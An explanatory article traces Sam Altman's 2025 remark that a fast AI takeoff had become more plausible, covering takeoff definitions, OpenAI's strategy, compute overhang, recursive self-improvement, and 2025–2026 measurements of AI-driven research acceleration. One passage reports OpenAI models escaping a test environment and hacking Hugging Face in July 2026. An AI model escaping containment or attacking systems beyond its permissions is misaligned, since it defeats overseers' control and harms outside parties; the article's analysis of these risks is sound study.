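# Sam Altman's January 2025 remark that a fast AI takeoff had become more plausible

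## What Altman said in January 2025 and what he meant by fast

On 31 January 2025, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, answered questions from the public on Reddit. In one answer, he wrote about how quickly artificial intelligence might advance once it can help to improve itself: "i personally think a fast takeoff is more plausible than i thought a couple ..."

Takeoff is the period from roughly the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people at most intellectual work, to the arrival of superintelligence, which far exceeds them at nearly all of it. A fast takeoff, unlike a slow one, happens too quickly for people and institutions to adjust along the way. Writers on the subject set the limit for "fast" anywhere from a few days to a few years, so Altman's remark is hard to interpret without knowing what he meant by the word.

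### The Reddit session

The session took place on a Friday afternoon, the day OpenAI released o3-mini, a small "reasoning model" that works through a problem in steps before it answers. OpenAI announced in a forum notice, *Reddit AMA with OpenAI’s Sam Altman, Mark Chen, Kevin Weil, Srinivas Narayanan*, that Altman and five colleagues would answer questions for an hour about the new model and the future of AI.

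OpenAI was under pressure that week. The Chinese company DeepSeek had a competing reasoning model, R1, which shows users its full chain of thought, and its app had just overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store, according to VICE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says They’ve ‘Been on the Wrong Side’* (2025). Altman conceded during the session that OpenAI would have a smaller lead than in earlier years. TechCrunch's *OpenAI Has Been on the ‘Wrong Side of History’ Concerning Open Source* (2025) added that the company was reportedly preparing one of the largest financing rounds in history while pursuing Stargate, a huge data center project. Headlines focused on Altman's admission about open source, the practice of publishing models for anyone to use. Fortune (2025) ran an AFP news agency report that opened with the admission, and TechCrunch gave the takeoff remark only one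 sentence.

The wording above is the same in two reports: Zvi Mowshowitz's *o3-mini Early Days and the OpenAI AMA* (2025), an issue of an AI newsletter, and VIVE's *OpenAI AMA* (2025), a post on a virtual-reality headset maker's blog. Neither includes the question Altman was answering. VIVE and TechCrunch both say it was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI, with people contributing less and less. Altman had earlier told the statistician Nate Silver that this possibility was "really scary" and that OpenAI was not pursuing it, according to a passage from Silver's book quoted in *Sam Altman apparently claims OpenAI doesn’t plan to do recursive self improvement*.

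So the remark was probably about a takeoff in which AI does much of the research, though Altman named no cause. The model he had come to discuss, o3-mini, was no sign that AI had begun doing so. Mowshowitz went through OpenAI's test results for it in the same newsletter. It scored 93% on coding questions from the company's interview for research engineers, but it failed entirely on a test that used pull requests, which are proposed changes to a body of code. The older GPT-4o had managed some of those. VIVE nevertheless took the remark as a hint that OpenAI's internal research might point toward exponential improvement, though Altman hadn't mentioned any research.

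Altman was comparing his view in January 2025 with his view around early 2023, when he had written that many people at OpenAI thought a slow takeoff safer. He could have written the same sentence if he had raised his estimate of a fast takeoff's probability from 2% to 5%, or from 30% to 60%.

### The podcast version

Altman had said nearly the same thing in a podcast interview earlier in January. He called a fast takeoff more "possible" (he later wrote "plausible" on Reddit) than he had thought a couple of years before. When the host asked how fast, Altman said it would take a small number of years, not a decade.

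The exchange circulates online without the name of the show. The show was probably *ReThinking*, a TED podcast on which the psychologist Adam Grant interviewed Altman that month. TED lists the episode, *Sam Altman on the future of AI and humanity* (2025), under 7 January, while Dyos (2025) dates it to 6 January in a Fortune article about the interview, *Sam Altman says the kid he’s expecting soon will never be smarter*. Dyos covered jobs, children and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), but not takeoff.

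I would be a mistake to make much of the change of adjective.

 

"More possible" in speech and "more plausible" in writing both mean that Altman had raised his estimate. The spoken remark also gives a length of time, which the Reddit remark does not. That length is imprecise, because "a small number" of years might be two or five, and Altman did not say which abilities would mark the start and end of the period. He was asked how fast a takeoff would be, so he probably meant the time from about human level to superintelligence.

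If the show was *ReThinking*, Altman also gave some idea in the same conversation of what he expected along the way. Dyos quotes him on agents that could take on work that now takes a whole organization many years. Altman said he suspected OpenAI would again have to work out new models to get there.

### Takeoff and timelines

People often confuse the speed of a takeoff with a timeline, which is how long it will be until AI reaches a given level. Altman made a well-known timeline claim in September 2024, when he wrote that superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days". Fortune (2024) calculated that 2,000 days is about five and a half years and 5,000 days is just under 14.

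That claim leaves the speed of the takeoff open. Suppose superintelligence arrives in ten years. AGI might come after two years, which would give governments eight years to respond before superintelligence, or after nine and a half, which would give them six months. In his January remark, Altman said that the period from AGI to superintelligence might be short, but he gave no date for its beginning, so a person could agree with him and still think AGI was forty years away.

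News of a model arriving ahead of schedule may therefore shorten timelines, but that alone does not support the remark. The news bears on takeoff only if it is evidence of how quickly further progress would follow, for instance if the model speeds up research.

### Two definitions of fast

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known scale of takeoff speeds in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. The speed determines what anyone can do in response. For example, no legislature could act during a takeoff that lasted an afternoon. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) presents Bostrom's scale alongside a later, economic definition.

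Bostrom reasoned about speed with a simple ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is for that effort to succeed. At first people supply most of the effort. Past a point that Bostrom called the crossover, the system's own work drives most of its improvement, so the effort grows as the system gets smarter. If effort is then proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls, intelligence grows even faster. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows at a steady pace. Recursive self-improvement therefore does not guarantee a fast takeoff. The outcome depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder, and much of the dispute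 is about that. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one.

A takeoff that lasts a small number of years is moderate on this scale, where a fast one takes "minutes to days". A reader who knew the term "fast takeoff" from Bostrom and saw only the Reddit remark would have thought Altman meant something far more abrupt than he had described on the podcast.

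Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed the economic definition in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds". He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, world output takes more than twenty years to double.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff. He argued that before anyone builds AI powerful enough to double the economy in a year, weaker AI will already be able to raise growth to something like 50%, likely years earlier. People who expect a fast takeoff tend to think that weaker systems will be much less useful, or that businesses will have too little time to adopt them.

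A fast takeoff in this sense would have few precedents. AI Impacts, a research group, searched estimates of world output for periods in which output doubled in less than a quarter of the time any earlier doubling had taken. It found two apparent cases, neither of them the Industrial Revolution. Output doubled in the six thousand years from 10,000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, and again in the thousand years from 4000 BC. The records for the earlier case are sparse.

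Without figures for output, we can't tell whether Altman's few years would count as fast or slow on Christiano's test. In a simple model, AI output just adds to human output and triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as people do to producing three times as much, which takes the total from 2 to 4 times human output. Four years before that year began, AI produced about an eightieth of what people did, so the total rose from about 1.01 to 2 over those four years. Ordinary growth in human output is enough to make that a full doubling, so the takeoff only just counts as slow.

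If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling of world output begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as people do. Over the previous four years, AI has added only about an eighth to world output, far less than a doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast. In either economy, going from AGI to superintelligence might take three years.

Christiano also wrote that a slow takeoff would take only a few years, with the world changing very quickly. The takeoff Altman called fast could therefore be moderate by Bostrom's definition and slow by Christiano's, even if all three agreed about what will happen.

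### The first reactions

The remark came at the end of a month of rumors that OpenAI had made a breakthrough. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) traced the rumors partly to teasers from OpenAI's staff and partly to a post by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen. Branwen theorized that reasoning models could produce the data needed to train their own successors. If so, OpenAI might have gone from leading work that rivals would copy in a few years to a takeoff, in which a model one or two generations after o3 would automate AI research.

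The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that there were good reasons for optimism but that many research problems remained unsolved. On 20 January Altman complained that "twitter hype is out of control again", said that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month, and told fans to cut their expectations "100x".

Eleven days later he wrote that a fast takeoff had become more plausible. The two statements are compatible, since the first was about what OpenAI had already built and the second was about how quickly AI might advance later. The denial counts against reading the Reddit remark as a coded announcement, but it does not refute Branwen's account of how a takeoff might work, which Altman did not address.

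In *Key Takeaways from OpenAI's Reddit AMA*, an early report for the AI news site Maginative, McKay called the remark a notable shift from Altman's more measured stance on the speed of AI progress. Altman did report a shift in that direction, but it is harder to tell how notable it was. He gave neither his old estimate nor his new one, and a takeoff of several years is still fairly measured compared with the minutes or days Bostrom described.

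TechCrunch was more sceptical, and its report followed the remark with a reminder that Altman was "notorious for overpromising" and had recently lowered OpenAI's bar for AGI. This is a fair reason not to treat his opinion as strong evidence about AI, especially when OpenAI was seeking a great deal of money. But the criticism applies less well to this remark, because he promised nothing and set no date. A fast takeoff was also not clearly good news for OpenAI, whose leaders had described a slow one as safer.

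Mowshowitz took the remark most seriously. He called it a hugely important question and urged Altman to write the piece that Altman had said it was probably time to write. He also compared the remark with the next exchange, in which a user asked what OpenAI would do if in 2030 it had a system that outperformed its best engineers and researchers. Altman replied that the most important effect of AGI would be faster scientific discovery. Srinivas Narayanan, a vice president of engineering, described agents that would work in the background and check in with their users.

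Mowshowitz thought these answers were far too modest for someone who had just raised the prospect of a fast takeoff. He overstated the first answer a little, writing as if Altman had called a fast takeoff likely rather than more plausible than before. But the mismatch is real. The user had described a system that beats OpenAI's own researchers, the very condition under which AI research might begin to speed up its own progress, and Altman answered that science improves the quality of life. Altman may just have been typing quickly, in a one-hour session full of questions about prices and release dates. He returned to the subject at greater length in later essays.

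## How the remark fits OpenAI's strategy before and after

Altman set out OpenAI's strategy in the February 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The company would release successively stronger models so that governments could write rules and people could work out what they wanted from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". This plan needs time between releases, and the fast takeoff that Altman called more plausible in January 2025 would leave little of it.

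### The case for building AGI early

Altman explained in a footnote why he thought an early AGI might be safer than a late one. The footnote appears in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a copy of the post with readers' replies. Altman wrote that, of the four combinations of early or late AGI and slow or fast takeoff, many people at OpenAI thought the safest was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". His reason was that a takeoff is less likely to be slow if AGI comes late, although a late AGI with a slow takeoff would leave more time to prepare.

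The argument assumes that training and running the first AGI will probably take an enormous amount of computing power. If someone builds it early, it may need about as much as anyone has. In that case, its developer can't run ten times as many copies, or train a far larger successor, until somebody makes more chips and builds more data centers. Progress after AGI has to wait for that construction, so people can study each system before the next one arrives.

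If AGI comes late, there may already be a compute overhang, researchers' term for existing computing power that a new AI method could use immediately. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, it falls to a sixteenth after ten years, so a company that could once have afforded 1,000 copies of an AGI could afford 16,000 with the same budget.

Altman also wrote that early AGI would make coordination easier. He didn't explain why, but presumably he was thinking of how few companies were then near the frontier.

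Altman presented the same four combinations to the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2023. According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, he said OpenAI was optimizing for a world of short timelines and slow takeoff, and added, "I'm very afraid of the fast takeoffs." When Fridman first raised the idea of a fast takeoff, Altman interjected, "Like in days." But to illustrate the combinations, he suggested comparing a one-year takeoff with one that took ten years, or five.

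The "small number of years" that Altman mentioned in January 2025 is well short of ten, but it could be close to the five he gave in 2023 as an example of a slow takeoff. Part of the change may therefore have been in how he used the word "fast". He also wrote in the 2023 post that even a transition that began slowly would probably go "pretty quickly in the final stages".

### Chips, critics and Stargate

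Some readers distrusted the argument because it recommended what OpenAI was already doing. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, asked readers to imagine ExxonMobil publishing an excellent statement on climate change. One reader, replying to the copied post, called the footnote a possible "post-hoc rationalization of the thing Sam wanted to do anyway" and thought the release of ChatGPT had started a race between companies. If so, OpenAI had both shortened timelines and made coordination harder.

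The reasoning also assumes that compute would be scarce if AGI arrived early, which is true only if developers are already using most of the compute they could get. In 2023 they could still have multiplied their computing power by spending more, and the arrival of AGI would have given them a strong reason to do so.

In early 2024 Altman was seeking money, reportedly as much as $7 trillion, to expand chip manufacturing. Critics asked why he would do this if he was worried about an overhang, a stock of idle chips. His defenders answered that the new chips would go straight into working AI systems, so no idle stock would form and developers would get feedback at every step. The critics replied that making fewer chips would be a simpler way to prevent an overhang.

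The two sides were partly arguing about what holds AI back. An overhang grows when the supply of chips gets ahead of the other things AGI needs. Delay alone doesn't make takeoff faster, because if everyone on Earth slept for twenty years, no chips would accumulate in the meantime. If the main thing missing is chips, AGI will arrive when there are just enough of them, and extra factories mostly bring that date forward. If the missing piece is an idea, every new factory adds to the chips available when someone has it.

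The same question applies to Stargate, the data center project that OpenAI and its partners announced on 21 January 2025, ten days before the Reddit session. They planned to spend $500 billion on it over four years. In *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (April 2026), Altman described the wider build-out as the most expensive infrastructure project ever. He thought demand for cheap intelligence was "effectively uncapped", which suggests that few of the chips will go unused.

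But chips already in use can be reassigned quickly. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its newest model, after early signs of dangerous hacking ability. Over the following week, the computing power going to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI could presumably move computing power to a promising new method just as fast. Altman also told Collison that OpenAI would get far more out of each chip than he had expected, which adds usable computing power without any construction. Stargate therefore adds to the overhang Altman warned of, even if every chip is in use.

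### What a faster takeoff does to the argument

The Reddit remark is compatible with the 2023 argument, which only compared an early AGI with a late one. Suppose Altman had put the chance of a fast takeoff at 10% if AGI came early and 40% if it came late, and by 2025 had raised these to 30% and 60%. He could truthfully have written that a fast takeoff had become more plausible, but early AGI would still have looked safer because its chance of a fast takeoff would still have been 30 points lower.

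The argument for starting early is weaker if better software alone can drive a takeoff. The same chips could then run stronger AI every month without waiting for construction, so starting early would bring less benefit with the same drawbacks. Scarce compute would still slow progress somewhat, because both human and AI researchers need it to test their ideas.

Altman's argument trades time before AGI for a slower takeoff. Building AGI ten years sooner may be worth it if the takeoff then lasts four years instead of one, since people can probably learn more about safety from powerful systems than from weak ones. It would be a terrible trade if the takeoff lasted only fourteen months instead of twelve. The argument is weakest for recursive self-improvement, which is probably what Altman's Reddit remark was about.

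In 2023, Altman had written that developers might need to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures", and that the most advanced of them might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased the compute for new models. Such an agreement might slow a takeoff even if a shortage of chips did not. OpenAI did not make these limits central to its public position until late 2026.

### From the remark to "The Gentle Singularity"

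In its next major statement, *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), OpenAI wrote that it had once seen AGI as a "discontinuous moment" but now saw it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It argued that if progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the statement tilted OpenAI toward releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. An earlier version, which Mowshowitz quoted in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, described the caution appropriate to a discontinuous world as "disproportionate" to the apparent power of today's systems. OpenAI later softened that word to "outsized".

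Continuous progress can still be fast. A series of small steps might take ten years or ten weeks. If it took ten weeks, nobody would learn much from one system before the next replaced it. The March statement is therefore consistent with Altman's remark, but it does not address the problem he raised.

In June 2025, Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". This time he gave a cause, which was that researchers could use AI to speed up AI research. If they could do a decade's work in a year, or in a month, he argued, the rate of progress would obviously be different. He called the current tools "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", since AI was helping people build better AI but wasn't rewriting its own code unaided.

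"The Gentle Singularity", which Altman published less than five months after the remark, is probably the piece he had said in January it was time to write, or as near as he came to it. But it is a poor explanation of the remark, because he did not say what had changed his mind or how long the takeoff would last. He described rapid progress but left out what makes it frightening. People could adapt to his takeoff, and living through it would feel "impressive but manageable", he wrote, because the singularity "happens bit by bit". He also used "takeoff" loosely, since he did not claim that anyone had built AGI yet.

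In November, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) similarly said that AI had passed the popular idea of the Turing test, a machine's ability to converse like a person, and that not much about the world had changed.

### A date for the automated researcher

Altman once told Nate Silver that OpenAI was not pursuing recursive self-improvement, but by 2025 the company had begun setting thresholds and dates for it. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to judge how dangerous a model is, to include self-improvement among the abilities it tracks. A model is rated "high" if, compared with the help OpenAI's researchers had in 2024, it helps each of them as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. It is rated "critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of model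 in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. OpenAI's example was taking about four weeks to make an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3.

That autumn OpenAI announced that it aimed to build an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, Heaven interviewed the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, about these goals. Pachocki did not expect systems "as smart as people in all ways" even by 2028, but he argued that they could transform the world anyway.

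On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal, the intern. It defined an intern as a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take an expert a few days. Heaven had described something more independent. In the six months before the announcement, more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. An intern may need that much help, but those tasks would take a person at most a working day, so the figure doesn't show how well the agents handle research that would take days.

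The figure that drew the most attention was the 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labor in OpenAI's research organization. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported this as more than three days of research output, but it measures how long the agents run, not what they achieve. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) also noted that the figure could easily be taken to mean three extra researchers for every human one. OpenAI met its September goal by its own definition, but people still decided what to research and which results to pursue.

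### From the takeoff to a call for limits

In a February 2026 interview in India, Altman said the takeoff would be faster than he had originally thought. This was a stronger claim than his Reddit remark, in which he only called a fast takeoff more plausible.

Altman's statements about whether the takeoff or singularity had begun were less consistent. On 29 April Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, joked that the singularity had begun on 1 January and that this was day 119. Altman called that a "reasonable enough guess" and said it felt as if "we are somehow in the takeoff", which he had already declared under way in June 2025. In July he told a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). By December he described the world as only "on the eve of the singularity". These phrases show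 how Altman felt about the pace of change, but they can't be used to measure it.

In August, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), Altman admitted that after GPT-4 appeared in 2023 he had expected AI to upend the software industry quickly, and that he had underestimated the inertia of businesses and people. He was still clicking through his own email and copying text by hand, although Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could do it for him. Such inertia delays the effects of AI, but it makes a fast takeoff more likely on Christiano's definition, because weaker AI then adds little to world output before much stronger AI arrives.

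OpenAI's tone changed after July 2026, when its models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In September, Altman argued that safety, not business pressure, must set the company's pace, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI conceded that it did not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement.

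Pachocki went further in an essay published the same day as the intern announcement, saying he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. But he also thought the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly was to build defenses. Kahn called this circular because it makes more powerful AI the answer to the dangers of powerful AI. Pachocki could reply that defenders need only enough capability to hold off attackers, but he would still have to say when to stop.

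On 23 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed industry-wide limits on AI models, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. The common yardstick would be perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted to keep building smarter AI but to "place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

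Altman gave his reasons on 6 December, on the podcast of the investment firm a16z. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, quotes him as saying that his confidence that "we push the button on full RSI [recursive self-improvement] and nothing goes wrong" was "not super-high". He therefore wanted limits on how fast and how far it could go, and he cared more about those than about a rule giving everybody access to new models before developers use them for automated research. In 2023 he had treated public release as the main way to make AI safe.

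Altman also said in the interview that in 2020 people could still roughly make out 2025, but that he now cannot predict 2029 with any confidence (凤凰网, *山姆奥特曼最新访谈*, 2026, a Chinese translation). *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called himself a natural accelerationist and described his support for a cap as a "regretful conclusion".

### Conviction or salesmanship

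Altman may have changed his mind about takeoff speed and then changed his company's policy. In 2023 he hoped that scarce chips and gradual releases would keep the takeoff slow. By 2025 he was less sure they would. In 2026, when agents were doing more of OpenAI's research and the company had already had one serious incident, he asked for limits that would also apply to OpenAI.

This account fits poorly with what Altman and OpenAI did in 2025. After saying that a fast takeoff, which he feared, had become more plausible, Altman spent the rest of the year promoting a huge expansion of computing power, and OpenAI set a date for automating its own research. The call for limits came 22 months after the Reddit remark but only four months after the Hugging Face incident, so the incident looks like the more immediate cause.

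A more cynical account is that talk of a takeoff helps OpenAI commercially. The January 2025 remark came while the company was reportedly preparing an enormous financing round. In 2026 it reused its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in *The work now within reach*, an essay about how more capable models let customers do more and spend more. Altman also used the July podcast to attack the "quite terrifying" visions of rival companies. Even shared limits can benefit a leading company because they make it harder for others to overtake it, and OpenAI was proposing the measure to be used.

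Commercial interest explains the 2023 argument and the building program fairly well, but it explains less well why Altman would tell a podcast run by investors that his company's central research project might go badly wrong. He had also raised the idea of limiting the growth of compute in February 2023 and said a month later that he feared fast takeoffs, long before the Hugging Face incident. Commercial interest and sincere concern probably both influenced him. A limit that held OpenAI back while a competitor caught up would test his sincerity better than anything he has said, and in early December 2026 he was still asking other developers to agree to a limit.

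## What has been measured since about the pace of AI research

In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman expected a takeoff because researchers could use AI to speed up AI research. By late 2026 several groups had tried to measure that speed-up, with widely differing results. The most direct attempt took place at Anthropic, the OpenAI competitor that makes the Claude models.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

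METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, had a small team at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied staff surveys, headcount, training compute and the test scores of released and unreleased models. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it examines.

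METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on clearly specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

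The result depends on how one draws the lines. METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 using other reasonable analyses of the same index, and the figure fell to 1.4 when it added models from other developers. METR suggested that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's older scores understated how good its models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do. The choice of index matters too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress in mathematics drives more of Epoch's. That would make AECI a better guide to AI's usefulness in AI research but a worse guide to AI in general.

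Including unreleased models raised the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier Anthropic figure was about 1.7, which someone looking only at public models could have attributed to a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared. The newer internal models make a jump alone hard to believe. But dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of posts on the forum LessWrong, and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times steeper also fits quite well.

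METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If so, and if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. If the pace is instead 1.4 times the old one, AI has added only about a third of the old pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other things besides AI had probably helped in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

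Readers can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR's staff saw all the evidence, but found that much of the redacted part had several plausible interpretations. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR might lose access in future if it criticized redactions.

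Anthropic does not seem to have exaggerated in public. Its public report in August put the speed-up of its research from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says METR used figures from the private version of the report to calculate that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the public data cannot establish whether Anthropic is above or below 2.

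### One speed-up or the start of several

OpenAI had an acceleration that looks much like Anthropic's, before AI agents were good enough to cause it. After METR's assessment, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast on ECI in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no change then but sped up by about the same factor in late 2025. If AI assistance had doubled the pace a second time, the leading models should now be improving about four times as fast as they did before 2024, and they aren't. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

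This would also help to explain why METR's figure drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, since some of them had sped up earlier. And it fits a result in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, but not on an index built from WeirdML, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggested that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of work.

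METR could answer that its attribution concerns why progress is still fast in late 2026 and that it saw evidence nostalgebraist did not, and it may well be right. But the public evidence doesn't separate the two accounts. The difference matters a lot for takeoff, because a gain from a new training method can leave progress faster but steady, as OpenAI's seems to have done, while under recursive self-improvement the pace should keep rising. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

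### A sevenfold change in pretraining loss

In late November, OpenAI released its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), along with its chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further to reason or follow instructions.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Take the negative natural logarithm of that probability, do the same for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the test text, and average the results:

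loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability of the correct token)

If the model gave "chocolate" a 25% chance, that token contributes 1.39 to the loss, also called log-perplexity; at 50%, it contributes 0.69. A lower loss is better, and the test text must be new to the model.

OpenAI tested 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, plots the models' losses against their release dates and fits two straight lines that meet at a break point. Before February 2026, loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased OpenAI model.

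The change is more modest in terms of probabilities. A model that typically gave the correct token a 50% chance would give it about 51% after a year at the old rate and 58% after a year at the new one. Nobody knows how to convert such a gain into ability. The ratio of seven is so large partly because the first line is nearly flat, although AI improved a great deal in those years. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in loss. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference in capability came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply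 to Pachocki, that loss does not depend on that second stage at all.

The acceleration is still surprising because, under standard scaling laws, each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last, so the curve should have been flattening. The acceleration could be partly an artifact. OpenAI admits that the test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the graph's shape came from OpenAI's method of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI also may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens, but that change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it can't explain a break in 2026. A shift toward code in the training data might matter more, because the test text is code.

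The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. On this account, OpenAI could then do a series of larger training runs with computing power it had been unable to use before. Greg Brockman described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Outsiders think the biggest runs take three or four months, which would fit within the five or six months that gw puts between Spud and GPT-6.2. gw presents this as the hypothesis to beat, not as established fact.

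On this account, the fall in loss came from human research and a compute overhang, which Altman had worried about in 2023. It would show how abruptly AI can improve when a new method makes use of chips that were already available, but not that AI is improving itself. The fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the overhang. Pachocki expects the larger, AI-assisted burst of pretraining advances to come later, possibly as soon as 2027. A second year at the new rate would be much better evidence of self-improvement than the first.

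### Longer tasks and worse rulers

A third kind of measurement asks what finished models can do. METR estimates how long a task can be, judged by the time a skilled person needs for it, before a model fails about half the time. Understanding AI, a newsletter, lists some of the results:

| Model | Released | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
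| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The length of tasks that AI models can complete doubled about every five months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, then doubled twice in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. Two doublings are too few to establish a new trend, but a fast takeoff would require this kind of acceleration.

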